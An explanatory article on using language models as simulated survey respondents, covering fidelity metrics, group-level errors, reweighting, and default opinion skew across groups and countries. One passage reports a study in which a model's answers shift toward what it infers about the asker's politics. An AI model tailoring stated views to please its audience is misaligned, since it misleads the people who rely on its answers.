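# Unequal accuracy of simulated survey answers across demographic groups, and how reweighting can magnify it

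## How language models are made to answer surveys for a population

A simulated respondent is a large language model that answers a survey question as a described person would. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, learn from large amounts of text to predict what words come next. A researcher writes a short description of a person, including details such as age, sex, education and region, puts it before the question, and records the model's answer. Repeating this with a thousand different descriptions produces results that look like an opinion poll but include no human respondents. People in the field call this silicon sampling or a synthetic survey. They call the simulated respondents digital twins when each description comes from one real person's records.

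Simulated answers match real opinion better for some demographic groups than for others. This matters more when the groups are combined into a total, which is what most users want. Calculating a total requires deciding how much weight to give each group, and giving more weight to a group whose simulated answers are wrong increases the effect of those errors on the total.

Researchers use language models to simulate survey respondents mostly because real people have become hard to reach. *Recalibrating the Compass* (Peng and Yang, 2025) describes how response rates have steadily fallen, which raises costs and makes samples less representative, and how bots and careless respondents spoil online survey data. Ambuj Tewari, a machine learning researcher at the University of Michigan, cites a survey provider that charges tens of thousands of dollars to put a ten-minute survey to 1,000 people. A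 language model will answer the same questions for a tiny fraction of that price.

### From a description to a percentage

The description of the person is the persona. Here is an invented one, of a fairly ordinary kind:

> You are a 58-year-old white woman living in Ohio. You finished high school, you go to church most weeks, and you think of yourself as a political moderate. Answer the survey question below as this person would. Reply with one of the options and nothing else.

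And here is a question to go with it:

> Do you approve or disapprove of the way the president is handling the job? Options: strongly approve; somewhat approve; somewhat disapprove; strongly disapprove; don't know.

The first step is to choose whom to simulate. The simplest source of profiles is a survey that real people have already taken. Verasight, a company that sells surveys of real people, turned 1,500 of its own respondents into personas and asked each persona a question about approval of Donald Trump. *Necessary for What?* (Wang, Shan and Ku, 2026) tried two other sources: anonymous person records from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey, and a public collection of made-up personas whose attributes match census distributions.

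Profiles vary considerably in detail. Some contain four demographic facts. The fullest version in the study by Wang and colleagues contained fifteen, along with the same person's answers to eight other questions. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors: Five Systematic Distortions* (2025) used personas at several levels of detail, from a full record to an empty one.

The program then prompts the model with one persona and one question, stores the reply and moves on to the next persona. This step involves small choices. Verasight, for example, shuffled the direction of its answer scale from one prompt to the next, as it does for human respondents, so that the order of the options would not favour one end.

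Researchers can collect answers in two ways, which can produce different poll results from the same model. They can let the model write a reply and match it to one of the listed options, or they can read off the probability the model assigns to each option and keep the whole set of probabilities, as Wang and colleagues did. Suppose a model gives each of ten simulated people a 60 percent chance of approving. Averaging the probabilities gives 60 percent approval, while taking each person's most likely answer gives 100 percent.

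Finally the researcher pools the answers, and two quantities that sound alike need separate names. A group's population share is the fraction of the real population that belongs to it. A group's weight is the fraction of the pooled result that its answers determine. If *w* is a group's weight and *s* is the fraction of its simulated members who approve, then

pooled approval = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … , with the weights adding up to 1.

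A group's weight in the simulated survey can differ from its share of the population. Suppose people over 65 make up 20 percent of a country but only 100 of the 1,000 personas, which gives them a weight of 10 percent. The researcher can raise this to 20 percent by counting each older person's answer 2.25 times, or by simulating another 125 older people, which gives the same result on average. Survey statisticians make this adjustment systematically for many small groups at once and call it post-stratification.

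### Where the practice came from

Most later studies start from *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022; journal version 2023). The researchers, political scientists and computer scientists at Brigham Young University, used GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. They took their profiles mainly from the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey of American voters, and built one simulated respondent for each real one.

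Argyle and colleagues began by arguing that a language model trained on text by and about many kinds of people contains many different biases, and that a suitable persona can select among them. Most people who worried about biased models had treated the bias as uniform across the whole model. Argyle and colleagues used the term "algorithmic fidelity" for the degree to which the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social circumstances in a model's output mirror those in particular human groups.

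They proposed four tests for it. First, readers should be unable to tell the generated answers from human ones. Second, readers should be able to infer from an answer roughly what sort of person the prompt described. Third, the answer should follow naturally from the prompt in form and content. Fourth, the patterns linking demographics, attitudes and behaviour should resemble those in human data. They set no numerical pass mark for any test, arguing that the right statistic depends on the data and the discipline.

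In the first of three studies, researchers asked GPT-3 to list four words describing Democrats and four describing Republicans, answering as people who had done the same task in an earlier survey. The GPT-3 side of the study cost $29. The researchers then hired 2,873 people to judge 7,675 of the lists without telling them which ones GPT-3 had written. The judges thought that 61.7 percent of the human lists and 61.2 percent of GPT-3's were written by people. They correctly guessed the list-writer's party 52.8 percent of the time from GPT-3's lists and 60.1 percent of the time from the human lists, compared with 33 percent expected by chance.

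In the second study, on voting, the team described each respondent in first-person sentences covering up to ten facts. They then measured how likely GPT-3 was to finish a sentence about that person's presidential vote with the Republican's name or the Democrat's. The table compares the results with the votes the respondents reported.

| Election | Republican share, GPT-3 | Republican share, real respondents | Individual votes that matched | Matches among pure independents |
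|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 39.1% | 40.4% | 85% | 59% |
| 2016 | 43.2% | 47.7% | 87% | 62% |
| 2020 | 47.2% | 41.2% | 89% | 53% |

These results were striking for 2022, particularly the last row, since GPT-3's training text ended in 2019. But much of the accuracy came from the personas including party identification and ideology. A model can guess how a strong Republican voted without a deep understanding of American society. Among strong partisans, the match was 97 percent in every year. Among pure independents, whose party label doesn't help predict their vote, GPT-3 did about as well as chance in 2020. Argyle and colleagues fairly point out that political scientists also find independents hard to predict.

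The table also shows that the error in the total grew from one election to the next, from 1.3 points to 4.5 to 6, even as the match on individual votes improved. A simulation can therefore get better at telling people apart while getting worse at estimating what they think as a whole, so anyone who wants to use the pooled number needs to check it directly.

For the third study, the team wrote a mock interview in which each persona had already answered most of the questions, and had GPT-3 supply the missing answer. They repeated this for a dozen items, including race, religion, education and vote. Then they compared how strongly each pair of items was associated in the human and simulated data, using Cramér's V, a measure that runs from 0 to 1. The human and simulated values differed by only 0.026 on average.

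The same idea had appeared a month earlier in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022), which reran classic human-subject experiments with simulated participants described only by a title and a surname. By 2024 researchers were more sceptical. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data? The Perils of Large Language Models*, Bisbee et al. (2024) asked whether the opinions a model gives for a persona match what similar people say on a real survey.

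The GPT-3 results made the method look plausible, but they come from one old model and one country. They also cover only party politics, a subject on which the internet has a great deal of text. They don't show how accurately a 2026 model would simulate, for example, Catholics' answers to questions about pensions.

### Who uses simulated respondents in 2026

Market researchers have adopted the practice most eagerly. The startup Simile raised $200 million in July 2026, at a $2 billion valuation, to build AI twins of consumers that companies can question instead of real customers (Dina, 2026, *Simile raises $200M to survey AI 'twins' of real consumers*). Political campaigns are interested for similar reasons. For *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, Karpas (2026) interviewed researchers about simulated focus groups, in which a campaign could test its messages on hundreds or thousands of invented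 voters.

Wang and colleagues note that social scientists use the method to fill in answers to questions that respondents skipped and to predict answers to new ones. Some are also trying it on elections. In *Polling Without People*, Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026) examined whether silicon samples can mimic the respondents in pre-election polls, as part of a set of forecasts for the 2026 US midterms.

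Survey organisations have been much less enthusiastic. In 2026, Pew Research Center, a large nonpartisan American pollster, built digital twins of its own panel members to test whether they worked. Smith et al. (2026) reported in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* that the twins estimated the public mood poorly and were especially error-prone for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. Pew does not use synthetic opinion in its actual polls. Deane (2026) writes in *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work* that real people answer the surveys, drawn from a randomly selected panel of roughly 10,000 adults.

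Verasight has published unfavourable tests as well. It earns its money from human panels, so it has an interest in the results, but they are still informative. Morris, Leff and Enns found in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* that one system came within 2.1 points of a real poll on Trump's approval but missed by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. It did best where there are already plenty of polls, which limits its usefulness as a substitute for polling. In Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, the synthetic data had a root-mean-square error (which penalises big misses) of 8.3 points on the margin, against 6.4 for averages of real polls, though the gap is modest and covers only 14 races.

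Simulated answers could also help the developers of an AI model decide what it should prefer when people disagree. One option is to ask the public, and simulating the public's answers costs less than collecting them. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, for instance, have proposed training a model toward the preferences of a simulated citizen assembly. Pooled preferences that a model learns to reproduce as its own are a value target. The steps are the same as those above, from choosing profiles to pooling answers, but the result shapes how a model behaves, and there is no later election result to check it against.

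### Right proportions, wrong answers

Argyle and colleagues recognized that people who write on the internet are not a cross-section of any country, so a model given no persona leans toward the views of those who wrote the most. To correct for this, they drew the personas from a representative survey, so that the mix of personas matched the population. They noted that this works only if the model answers accurately for each kind of person, which choosing the right personas does not ensure.

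Suppose a country consists of two equal groups, and 70 percent of one and 30 percent of the other support some policy, so overall support is 50 percent. A model simulates the first group perfectly but puts the second group's support at 10 percent. Weighting each group by one half gives an estimate of 40 percent. Simulating a hundred times as many people in the same proportions would still give 40 percent, with a smaller margin of error.

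## What it means to simulate a group faithfully

In the two-group country, the model put the second group's support at 10 percent when the real figure was 30. This is a failure of group fidelity, which is how closely a demographic group's simulated answers match its real ones. For a question with *K* answer options, let *p*ₖ be the fraction of the group's real members who choose option *k*, and *p̂*ₖ the fraction of its simulated members who do. Fidelity on that question is high when the two lists of fractions are close, and overall fidelity is an average over many questions. Fidelity depends on the combination of model, group, questions and prompt, so a claim that a model simulates Catholics well is incomplete unless the questions are specified.

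### Four kinds of match

People who call a simulation accurate can mean any of four things. Suppose 6 of 10 rural respondents and 3 of 10 urban respondents support a new road.

- A simulation matches individuals if each simulated respondent gives the same answer as the real person with that profile.
- It matches a group's distribution if 6 of the 10 simulated rural respondents support the road, whichever six they are.
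- It matches the difference between groups if rural support is 30 points above urban support.
- It matches the pooled total if 45 percent support the road overall.

A simulation that matches every individual's answer also gets each group's distribution, the difference between groups and the total right. Getting every group's distribution right guarantees the difference and, with the right weights, the total. The reverse implications don't hold. If the real counts are 6 rural and 3 urban supporters, a simulation with 9 rural and 6 urban supporters gets the difference right but both groups wrong. One with 3 rural and 6 urban supporters gets the total right but swaps the two groups' counts. Even a simulation with the correct 6 rural supporters may match as few as 2 of the 10 rural respondents' answers if it assigns support to the wrong people.

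A pooled estimate doesn't require the model to match each person's answer. Demographics don't determine what a person thinks, and *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) points out that the model can't distinguish people with identical profiles. Suppose 70 percent of the people with some profile approve of the president. A model that answers "approve" for all of them is right about 70 percent of individuals but estimates approval at 100 percent. A model that answers "approve" at random 70 percent of the time gets the distribution right but matches only 58 percent of individuals (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). A researcher who tunes prompts for individual accuracy can therefore make the pooled estimate worse.

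Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, had three current models predict how 340 people had answered two vaccine questions in the 2022 General Social Survey, a long-running American survey. On the question about confidence in federal oversight of vaccine safety, rewriting the prompt as a formal survey record raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's agreement with individuals but moved its overall distribution of answers further from the real one. The other two models did not show both effects, so a prompt validated on one model needs checking again on another.

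### Four ways to measure the error

Total variation distance is the share of respondents who would have to change their answers to turn one distribution into the other:

TV(*p*, *p̂*) = ½ (|*p*₁ − *p̂*₁| + |*p*₂ − *p̂*₂| + … + |*p*ₖ − *p̂*ₖ|).

Total variation distance can compare any two distributions, including those of a group and the whole population. *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (Rennard and Xypolopoulos, 2026) gives an example from a Pew question on worry about paying bills. American adults split 34, 40 and 26 percent between "a lot", "a little" and "not at all", while those earning over $100,000 split 12, 43 and 45. The distance is ½ (0.22 + 0.03 + 0.19) = 0.22. When GPT-4o-mini simulated the same two populations, the distance was 0.55. The model shifted high earners' answers in the right direction, but 2.5 times as far as in the survey.

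Total variation ignores the order of the options, which matters on an approval scale. Wasserstein distance, also known as earth mover's distance, takes the order into account by measuring how far answers have to move. If *F*ₖ is the fraction of real members who choose option *k* or any option before it, and *F̂*ₖ is the simulated version, then

W = (|*F*₁ − *F̂*₁| + … + |*F*ₖ₋₁ − *F̂*ₖ₋₁|) / (*K* − 1).

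Dividing by *K* − 1 keeps the result between 0 and 1. Suppose a group's real answers, from "strongly approve" to "strongly disapprove", are 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent. One simulation moves 20 percent of the group from "strongly approve" to "somewhat approve", and another moves them to "strongly disapprove". Total variation is 0.2 in both cases. Wasserstein distance is 0.2/3 ≈ 0.07 for the small move and 0.6/3 = 0.2 for the large one.

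Neither distance gives the direction of the error, and for pooling the direction is what counts, because errors in opposite directions can cancel. The signed error of a group is its simulated mean (or the simulated share who approve) minus the real one:

*b*₉ = *ŝ*₉ − *s*₉, where *g* is the group.

In the two-group country, the signed error is 0 for the first group and −20 points for the second. On a five-point question about whether vaccines are safe, Huang and Lee's whole-sample signed errors were +0.67 for GPT-5.4-mini, −0.56 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and +0.05 for Gemini 3 Flash, where a positive number means too much agreement. A distribution can be badly shaped even when its signed error is near zero. Gemini put 63 percent of its predictions in a single category, and its Wasserstein distance, counted in steps of the scale, was 0.38. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) found that personas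 also tend to distort the shape, by squeezing a group's answers toward one stereotypical response.

The fourth measure is the range of signed errors across groups, the largest minus the smallest. Here it is 0 − (−20) = 20 points. If the estimates for both groups were 20 points too low, the range would be zero, and the pooled estimate would be 20 points too low under any weights. Equal errors in two groups also cancel in the difference between them, as *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) notes, citing work by Zerhoudi. The range is the measure to check before reweighting, because when it is small, the pooled error is about the same whatever the weights, even if the group errors are large.

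### Right totals from wrong groups

Matching a whole population's answers is weak evidence that a model matches the groups within it. *Population Fidelity* (da Silva, Lukk and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with three groups of equal size whose opinions on a 0-to-10 scale average 4, 5 and 6. One hypothetical model gives every group the whole population's distribution of answers. Another keeps the groups in order but moves their averages apart, to 3.34, 5 and 6.66. A third swaps the answers of the second and third groups. All three reproduce the population's distribution exactly and have almost the same average error per group.

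To tell such models apart, da Silva and colleagues compute a Population Fidelity Score from three parts. Accuracy is 1 minus the average Wasserstein distance between each real group and its simulated version. Adaptability takes the median distance between pairs of groups in the simulation and the same median in the survey, and divides the smaller by the larger. Structure is the rank correlation between the two sets of pairwise distances, with negative values set to zero, so it is high when the same pairs of groups are far apart in both. The score is the cube root of the product of the three parts, so a zero on any part makes the whole score zero.

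| Imaginary model | Accuracy | Adaptability | Structure | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answers for every group | 0.93 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Groups pushed apart | 0.93 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Two groups swapped | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

The total for the two swapped groups is right only when they have equal weight. If the second group has half of all the weight and the third has a sixth, the real average is 4.83, but the simulated average is 5.17.

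Real models resemble these imaginary ones. da Silva and colleagues simulated answers to four questions from the World Values Survey, on happiness, political ideology, religious attendance and trust, for up to 687 demographic groups in five countries. Across 164 combinations of model version, question and way of collecting answers, median accuracy was 0.832 and median structure was 0.060. They also tried a predictor that ignores demographics and gives every group the average of the real answers. It scored between 0.848 and 0.915 on accuracy, and matched or beat the models in 157 of the 164 cases. This predictor can't replace a survey because it needs the real answers, but its scores make an accuracy of 0.83 much less impressive.

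Training the models further on Mexican survey answers moved the simulated Mexican average 0.038 closer to the real one, on a scale from 0 to 1, but the Population Fidelity Score within Mexico fell by 0.010.

Multiplying the parts is arguably harsh. A plain average raises the mean score from 0.243 to 0.451. Structure matters little to someone who wants only a national total at fixed weights, but it matters more if they plan to change the weights, because the total then depends on which group gave which answers.

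### Right totals without respondents

A model can also produce good totals without simulating any people. Doudkin (2026), in *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, built panels of 500 personas, each with four demographic attributes, and gave them "choose all that apply" questions. The main comparison used two sets of questions from an American survey, on media use and life events, and one from a German survey, on the most important political issues. Doudkin then asked the same models, with no persona, what percentage of the population would choose each option. These direct estimates were off by 6.27 percentage points on average, compared with 12.39 for the panels, and were more accurate in all nine comparisons.

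The panels did badly partly because in 66 of 128 combinations of model and option, no simulated person chose the option. Two of five models produced no American who had visited an emergency room, though 22.1 percent of real respondents had. When Doudkin asked each persona how likely it was to choose each option, no option came out empty and the average error fell to 5.34 points (after an adjustment for the German limit of two answers). That format beat the direct question in four of the nine comparisons, so asking directly isn't always best. The result supports a narrower claim that I think is more useful. Matching a published total can't show that the personas work, because a model can match it without simulating anyone.

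Doudkin also calculated real answers for three narrow demographic groups that no published table covers. Repeating the national figures for these groups gave an error of 7.00 points, compared with averages of 7.47 for the direct question and 7.65 for the better of the two panel formats, though this test covered only three groups and two models. In a later exploratory analysis of thirty more groups, the simulated probabilities tended to rank the groups in the right order on a given option, with median correlations of 0.79 and 0.86 for the two models, but their overall level was off by about 4.5 points per option. Doudkin estimated one correction per option from ten groups with known answers and applied it to the others. This cut one model's error from 6.08 to 4.42 points and the other's from 5.09 to 2.77, compared with 4.87 for repeating the national figures. A large part of the signed error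 was therefore common to all groups, and that part is comparatively easy to correct with some real data. Doudkin works for a company with a commercial interest in synthetic panels, though the main results count against the way such companies usually validate them.

A simulation can match a group's percentages on every question and still misrepresent how answers combine within each person. Suppose half of a group supports gun control, half supports abortion rights, and these are mostly the same people. A simulation that assigns the two answers independently gets both percentages right but creates far too many people who hold only one of these views. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, measured how well simulations reproduce people's full sets of answers, using 100 questions from each of two American surveys. Six models each simulated 100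 respondents for each of several hundred demographic groups. For every real respondent, Kumagae and Kaneko measured the distance to the simulated respondent with the most similar full set of answers. They took the 95th percentile of these distances, to focus on the people the simulation covers worst, and divided it by the same figure among real respondents. A ratio of 1 means that the simulation covers the group as well as a second sample of real people would.

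| Source of the respondents | World Values Survey | American National Election Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Six language models | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |
| The same models, percentages corrected | 1.13–1.15 | 1.18–1.23 |
| Each answer drawn independently from real percentages | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Statistical model that also uses real correlations | 1.04 | 1.09 |

The models did worse than a method that ignores how answers relate to each other, though that method had the group's real percentages to work from. The corrected row is a fairer comparison because the models had the real percentages too, and they still fell well short of the simple statistical model. Larger models and more reasoning narrowed the gap in most cases but didn't close it. This matters for questions about which views go together, such as how many people would accept a package of policies, but it doesn't affect estimates of how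 many people approve of one policy.

### Default skew and fidelity under a persona

Default skew is the lean of a model's answers toward some groups' opinions when the prompt contains no persona. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) reports that earlier audits consistently placed large chat models on the libertarian left. A model can imitate conservatives well or badly whether its default answers lean liberal or match the national average.

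The default can also change with hints about who is asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) tested this with partisan Pew questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers lay a Wasserstein distance of 0.258 from those of Democrats with a plain prompt, 0.324 when the asker was "an ordinary American", and 0.675 with a cue that the asker was on the right.

*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that a model's default answers are separate from its ability to imitate other views. The researchers trained models toward one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individualism over collectivism. The favoured side soon became the default almost everywhere, and with more training the models also lost the ability to answer from the other side when told to. The researchers then briefly trained the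 Llama-3.1 versions to recognise which answer expresses which view. These models' success rate at taking either side on request rose from near zero to over 90 percent on new questions, while the lopsided default mostly stayed.

Still, following an instruction to prioritise personal autonomy is easier than simulating a group. A model can argue both sides of an issue well and still give the wrong share of rural Catholics on each.

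A persona also doesn't correct a model's errors about the population as a whole, and these account for much of the error in the persona's answers. Rennard and Xypolopoulos compared a model's errors for a persona with two attributes with its errors for an unrelated group on the same question. The errors were similar in direction, with a median cosine similarity of 0.84, where 1 means the same direction. After they removed the model's error about "the average American", the similarity dropped to 0.28.

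### Is the "average" opinion a mixture of the groups?

Some users skip the groups and ask a model to answer as an average person. That answer ought to be a mixture of the answers it gives for the groups. Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2026), in *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, a paper at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, tested whether it is. They had models rate how harmful various claims were to specific groups, on a six-point scale, as men, as women and as average people. If only those two groups make up the population, then for each claim

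average rating = *q* × men's rating + (1 − *q*) × women's rating,

for some *q* between 0 and 1. If simulated men give a claim a 2 and simulated women give it a 4, an average of 5 is impossible whatever the mix.

The weak version of the test requires only that the average fall between the two groups on most claims about a topic, so *q* may change from claim to claim. The strong version requires a single *q* for the whole topic, as there would be if the model simulated the same population for every claim. Neumann and colleagues tested 96 combinations of six models, four divisive topics and four wordings of the "average" prompt. Only 12 passed the weak test when 80 percent of claims had to fit, and only 2 passed at 90 percent. A single *q* was plausible in 19 of the 96.

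The weak test is harder to pass than it sounds when the simulated groups barely differ, so these results may be less bad than they look. If a model had the same underlying rating for men, women and average people, random variation alone would put the average person's rating outside the range of the other two about two times in three. Several of the models did understate gender differences. On abortion claims, GPT-5-mini's gap between women and men was 1.89 points lower than the gap among human raters. So some of the failures probably come from groups that are too similar rather than from an incoherent average. Passing wouldn't prove much either, since a model can be consistent and wrong about both groups. Still, the test costs almost nothing and needs no large human survey, and when a model fails it, it is unclear whose average the model is reporting.

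### Small groups look worse than they are

Checking fidelity requires real answers, which come from samples. If half of a group approves of something, a survey of 50 members has a standard error of √(0.25/50), or 7.1 points. A simulation that matched the group's true approval rate would still differ from the survey result by about 5.6 points on average. With 2,000 members, the average difference would be 0.9 points. So even if a model simulated every group equally well, it would appear less accurate for small groups.

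Rennard and Xypolopoulos nearly mistook sampling noise for lower accuracy on rare groups. They compared eight models with 15 Pew surveys, for every combination of up to three attributes that had at least 20 real respondents. The raw errors were largest for rare combinations such as Republican atheists, whose total variation distance was 0.277. They attributed 0.099 of that to sampling noise, which left 0.178, below the average for more typical groups. After this correction, rarer groups no longer had larger errors overall. The subtraction is approximate, because total variation distances don't strictly add. Stronger evidence comes from groups with at least 100 respondents, where no correction was needed and rarer groups didn't have larger errors either.

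The right way to subtract the noise depends on the measure. For signed errors it is simple, because the expected squared error splits exactly in two:

expected observed error² = true error² + standard error².

Suppose a simulation appears to be 9 points off for a group of 50 people who are evenly divided. The squared error is 81. Sampling error accounts for 50 of that, and the remaining 31 corresponds to a true error of about 5.6 points. A single question can easily give a negative remainder, so it's better to average the squared errors over many questions before subtracting the sampling error.

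One can estimate a noise floor by randomly splitting a group's real respondents into two halves and measuring the total variation distance between them. Rennard and Xypolopoulos got 0.079 for groups defined by one attribute, 0.120 for two and 0.147 for three. GPT-4o-mini's errors were well above this floor, at 0.212, 0.238 and 0.269. The comparison also favors the models, because each half has only half the people, so the halves differ from each other about twice as much as the full sample differs from the truth.

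Comparisons across many groups need their own correction for noise. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that noise inflates the usual summaries of how unevenly a model performs, including the range. If ten groups have identical true errors and each measurement has a standard error of 5 points, the expected range is about 15 points. A range has no simple correction formula, but the variance of the groups' measured errors can be corrected by subtracting the average squared standard error. Another option is to split every group's respondents in half and take the covariance of the two sets of group averages, which keeps only the variation that both halves share. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) used a split of this kind and found that about a fifth of the variance between societies in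 its survey averages was noise.

The same problem affects the Population Fidelity results. The happiness data contain 26,981 respondents in 687 groups, or about 39 per group, so even a perfect simulator would score below 1 on structure. But noise probably doesn't fully explain a median of 0.060. In the earlier study by Boelaert and colleagues that supplied the groups and questions, a plain linear model using only demographics predicted the groups' answers better than the language models did.

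*What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* expresses a model's error as the number of real respondents whose sampling error would be just as large. For an evenly divided group, a simulation that is 5 points off is as accurate as a sample of 0.25/0.05² = 100 real people, however many people it simulates.

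## Which groups are simulated worst

The first large studies of opinion representation in language models measured default skew, which is how a model's answers lean when the prompt gives no persona. People still cite these studies as evidence of which groups a model can't simulate, although they mostly didn't test that. Most tests of persona fidelity, in which the prompt tells the model whom to imitate, came later, and their results show a less clear pattern.

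### American groups, without a persona

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, built OpinionQA, a dataset of 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew surveys. It includes the answers of the American public as a whole and of 60 demographic groups. The researchers put the questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs and recorded the probability each model gave to each answer. They scored each model against each group as 1 minus the average Wasserstein distance between their answer distributions, so a score of 1 means a perfect match.

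None of the models matched the public well. All 60 groups' answers were closer to the national distribution than any model's were. Most models differed from the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change.

Which groups a model matched best by default depended on its training. Base models, which have only learned to continue text from the internet, gave answers closest to those of lower-income people, moderates, Protestants and Catholics. OpenAI had trained some of its models further on human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and the developer trains it toward the ones they prefer. Those models gave answers closest to those of liberal, well-educated and high-income people. The scores below are for the base model davinci and text-davinci-003, a later model trained on human feedback.

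| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

Every group in the table, including liberals and high earners, is further from text-davinci-003 than from davinci. People usually describe this change as a move toward liberals and the rich, but the scores of those groups fell too, only by less than those of conservatives and low earners. The gap between the richest and poorest groups is only 0.024 in one model and 0.016 in the other, in opposite directions, while the drop from one model to the other is between 0.05 and 0.11. So the weak match with all groups was a bigger problem than the favouring of one group over another.

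Much of the drop probably comes from text-davinci-003 typically putting more than 99 percent of the probability on a single option, even on topics where the members of every group disagree with each other. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99 percent, higher than even liberals gave him. Human feedback may not account for the whole difference, since the two models differ in other ways. The ranking of groups for AI21's model trained with human feedback was similar to the ranking for the base models, so this kind of training doesn't always reverse it.

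A few groups scored low with all nine models: people aged 65 and over, widowed people, Mormons and people who often attend religious services. Santurkar and colleagues point out that OpenAI's own account of its human-feedback training listed almost no raters aged 65 or over. That may partly explain the low scores for older people, but it can't be the whole reason, because the base models were trained without raters and also represented older people badly. Older people also write less of the text on the internet, which would affect both kinds of model.

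These are models from 2022 and earlier, and nobody would choose one of them for a survey today.

### Countries, without a persona

In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) made the same kind of comparison across countries. Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 questions from Pew's international surveys and the World Values Survey. They tested one model, made by their employer, Anthropic. By default, its answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

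Most of the model's training text was in English and most of its human raters were North American, which is an obvious possible explanation for the pattern. The researchers were surprised to find that varying the amount of human-feedback training had no strong effect on whose opinions the model's answers resembled. Their finding is a reason not to assume that the OpenAI results apply to human feedback in general.

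The model could be far off even for the best-represented country. One question asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more. The model put 1.35 percent of its probability on a strong economy, an answer that 41 percent of Americans, 49 percent of Turks and 83 percent of Russians chose. It was 40 points off for Americans and 82 for Russians.

In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) gave this pattern its best-known name, WEIRD, a term from cultural psychology that stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic. They asked an OpenAI model the World Values Survey questions 1,000 times each and compared the results with the answers of 94,278 people in 65 nations. The model's answers were closest to those from the United States and Uruguay, followed by a cluster including Canada, Great Britain, Australia and Germany, and furthest from those from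 Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan.

For each nation, they then calculated how strongly the model's answers correlated with people's average answers, and compared this with a published measure of the nation's cultural distance from the United States. The model's answers tended to be less similar to people's in more culturally distant nations, with a correlation of −0.70 between similarity and distance across the 49 nations with data. Similarity tended to be higher in nations with higher incomes and higher scores on the United Nations' Human Development Index (a correlation of 0.85 for both).

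The study compares nations, and "educated" in WEIRD describes a society with a lot of schooling. It doesn't compare people with more and less schooling inside one country. Anyone who cites it to argue that models simulate graduates better than school leavers is guessing, perhaps reasonably, that the pattern between nations also holds within them. The study also measures only the skew in the model's default answers, so it can't show how well the model would have done if told to answer as an Ethiopian.

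Western countries tend to be rich, and rich countries tend to have more schooling, so a single correlation can't show which of these matters. In *Whose Values Prevail?* (2025), Qi, Papyshev and colleagues measured all five WEIRD characteristics separately for 64 countries and territories. They tested which ones predicted the Wasserstein distance between people's answers and those of GPT-3.5 Instruct on 47 questions. National income was the strongest predictor, with a standardized coefficient of −0.47, meaning that the distance shrank as income rose. Being Western came second at −0.32. Average years of schooling had a coefficient of −0.12, which chance could easily produce.

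These estimates are rough because they come from only 64 countries and the five characteristics are correlated, and the estimate for being Western is barely statistically significant. The model also represented East Asia and Russia relatively well, which doesn't fit a simple divide between the West and everyone else. Qi and colleagues had to use an older model because newer ones such as GPT-4 tended to give extreme probabilities and refused to answer more often.

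### What a persona changes

Adding a persona usually brings a model's answers closer to those of the group it names, but it does not usually make the model equally accurate for all groups.

Santurkar and colleagues tested this on 500 contentious questions and 22 groups. Most models moved somewhat closer to each group when told to answer as a member, but none of the gaps between groups disappeared. *AI Political Opinions Differ from Most Americans*, a summary of the study published by DeepLearning.AI, reports that when text-davinci-003 answered as a member of each party, its score rose from 0.718 to 0.767 against Democrats and from 0.679 to 0.748 against Republicans. The gap between the parties narrowed from 0.039 to 0.019, but both scores remained well below 1.

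Even this modest gain is probably overstated. The researchers tried three wordings of the persona and, for each question, kept the one whose results came closest to the group's real answers. Someone running a simulated survey doesn't have the real answers, so they can't choose a wording this way.

Country personas also reduce some errors and introduce others. When Durmus and colleagues asked a model how someone from China or Russia would answer, its answers became most similar to those of people in that country. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish without naming a country did not have this effect. But the Russian persona increased the error on whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. About 31 percent of Russians call it unacceptable. The model gave that answer 0.8 percent of the time by default and 73.9 percent of the time as a Russian, so it went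 from underestimating the share by 30 points to overestimating it by 43.

In a study by Qi and colleagues, naming the country brought GPT-3.5 Instruct's answers slightly closer to people's overall. It also weakened the advantages of rich countries and of Western countries, though both remained clearly detectable.

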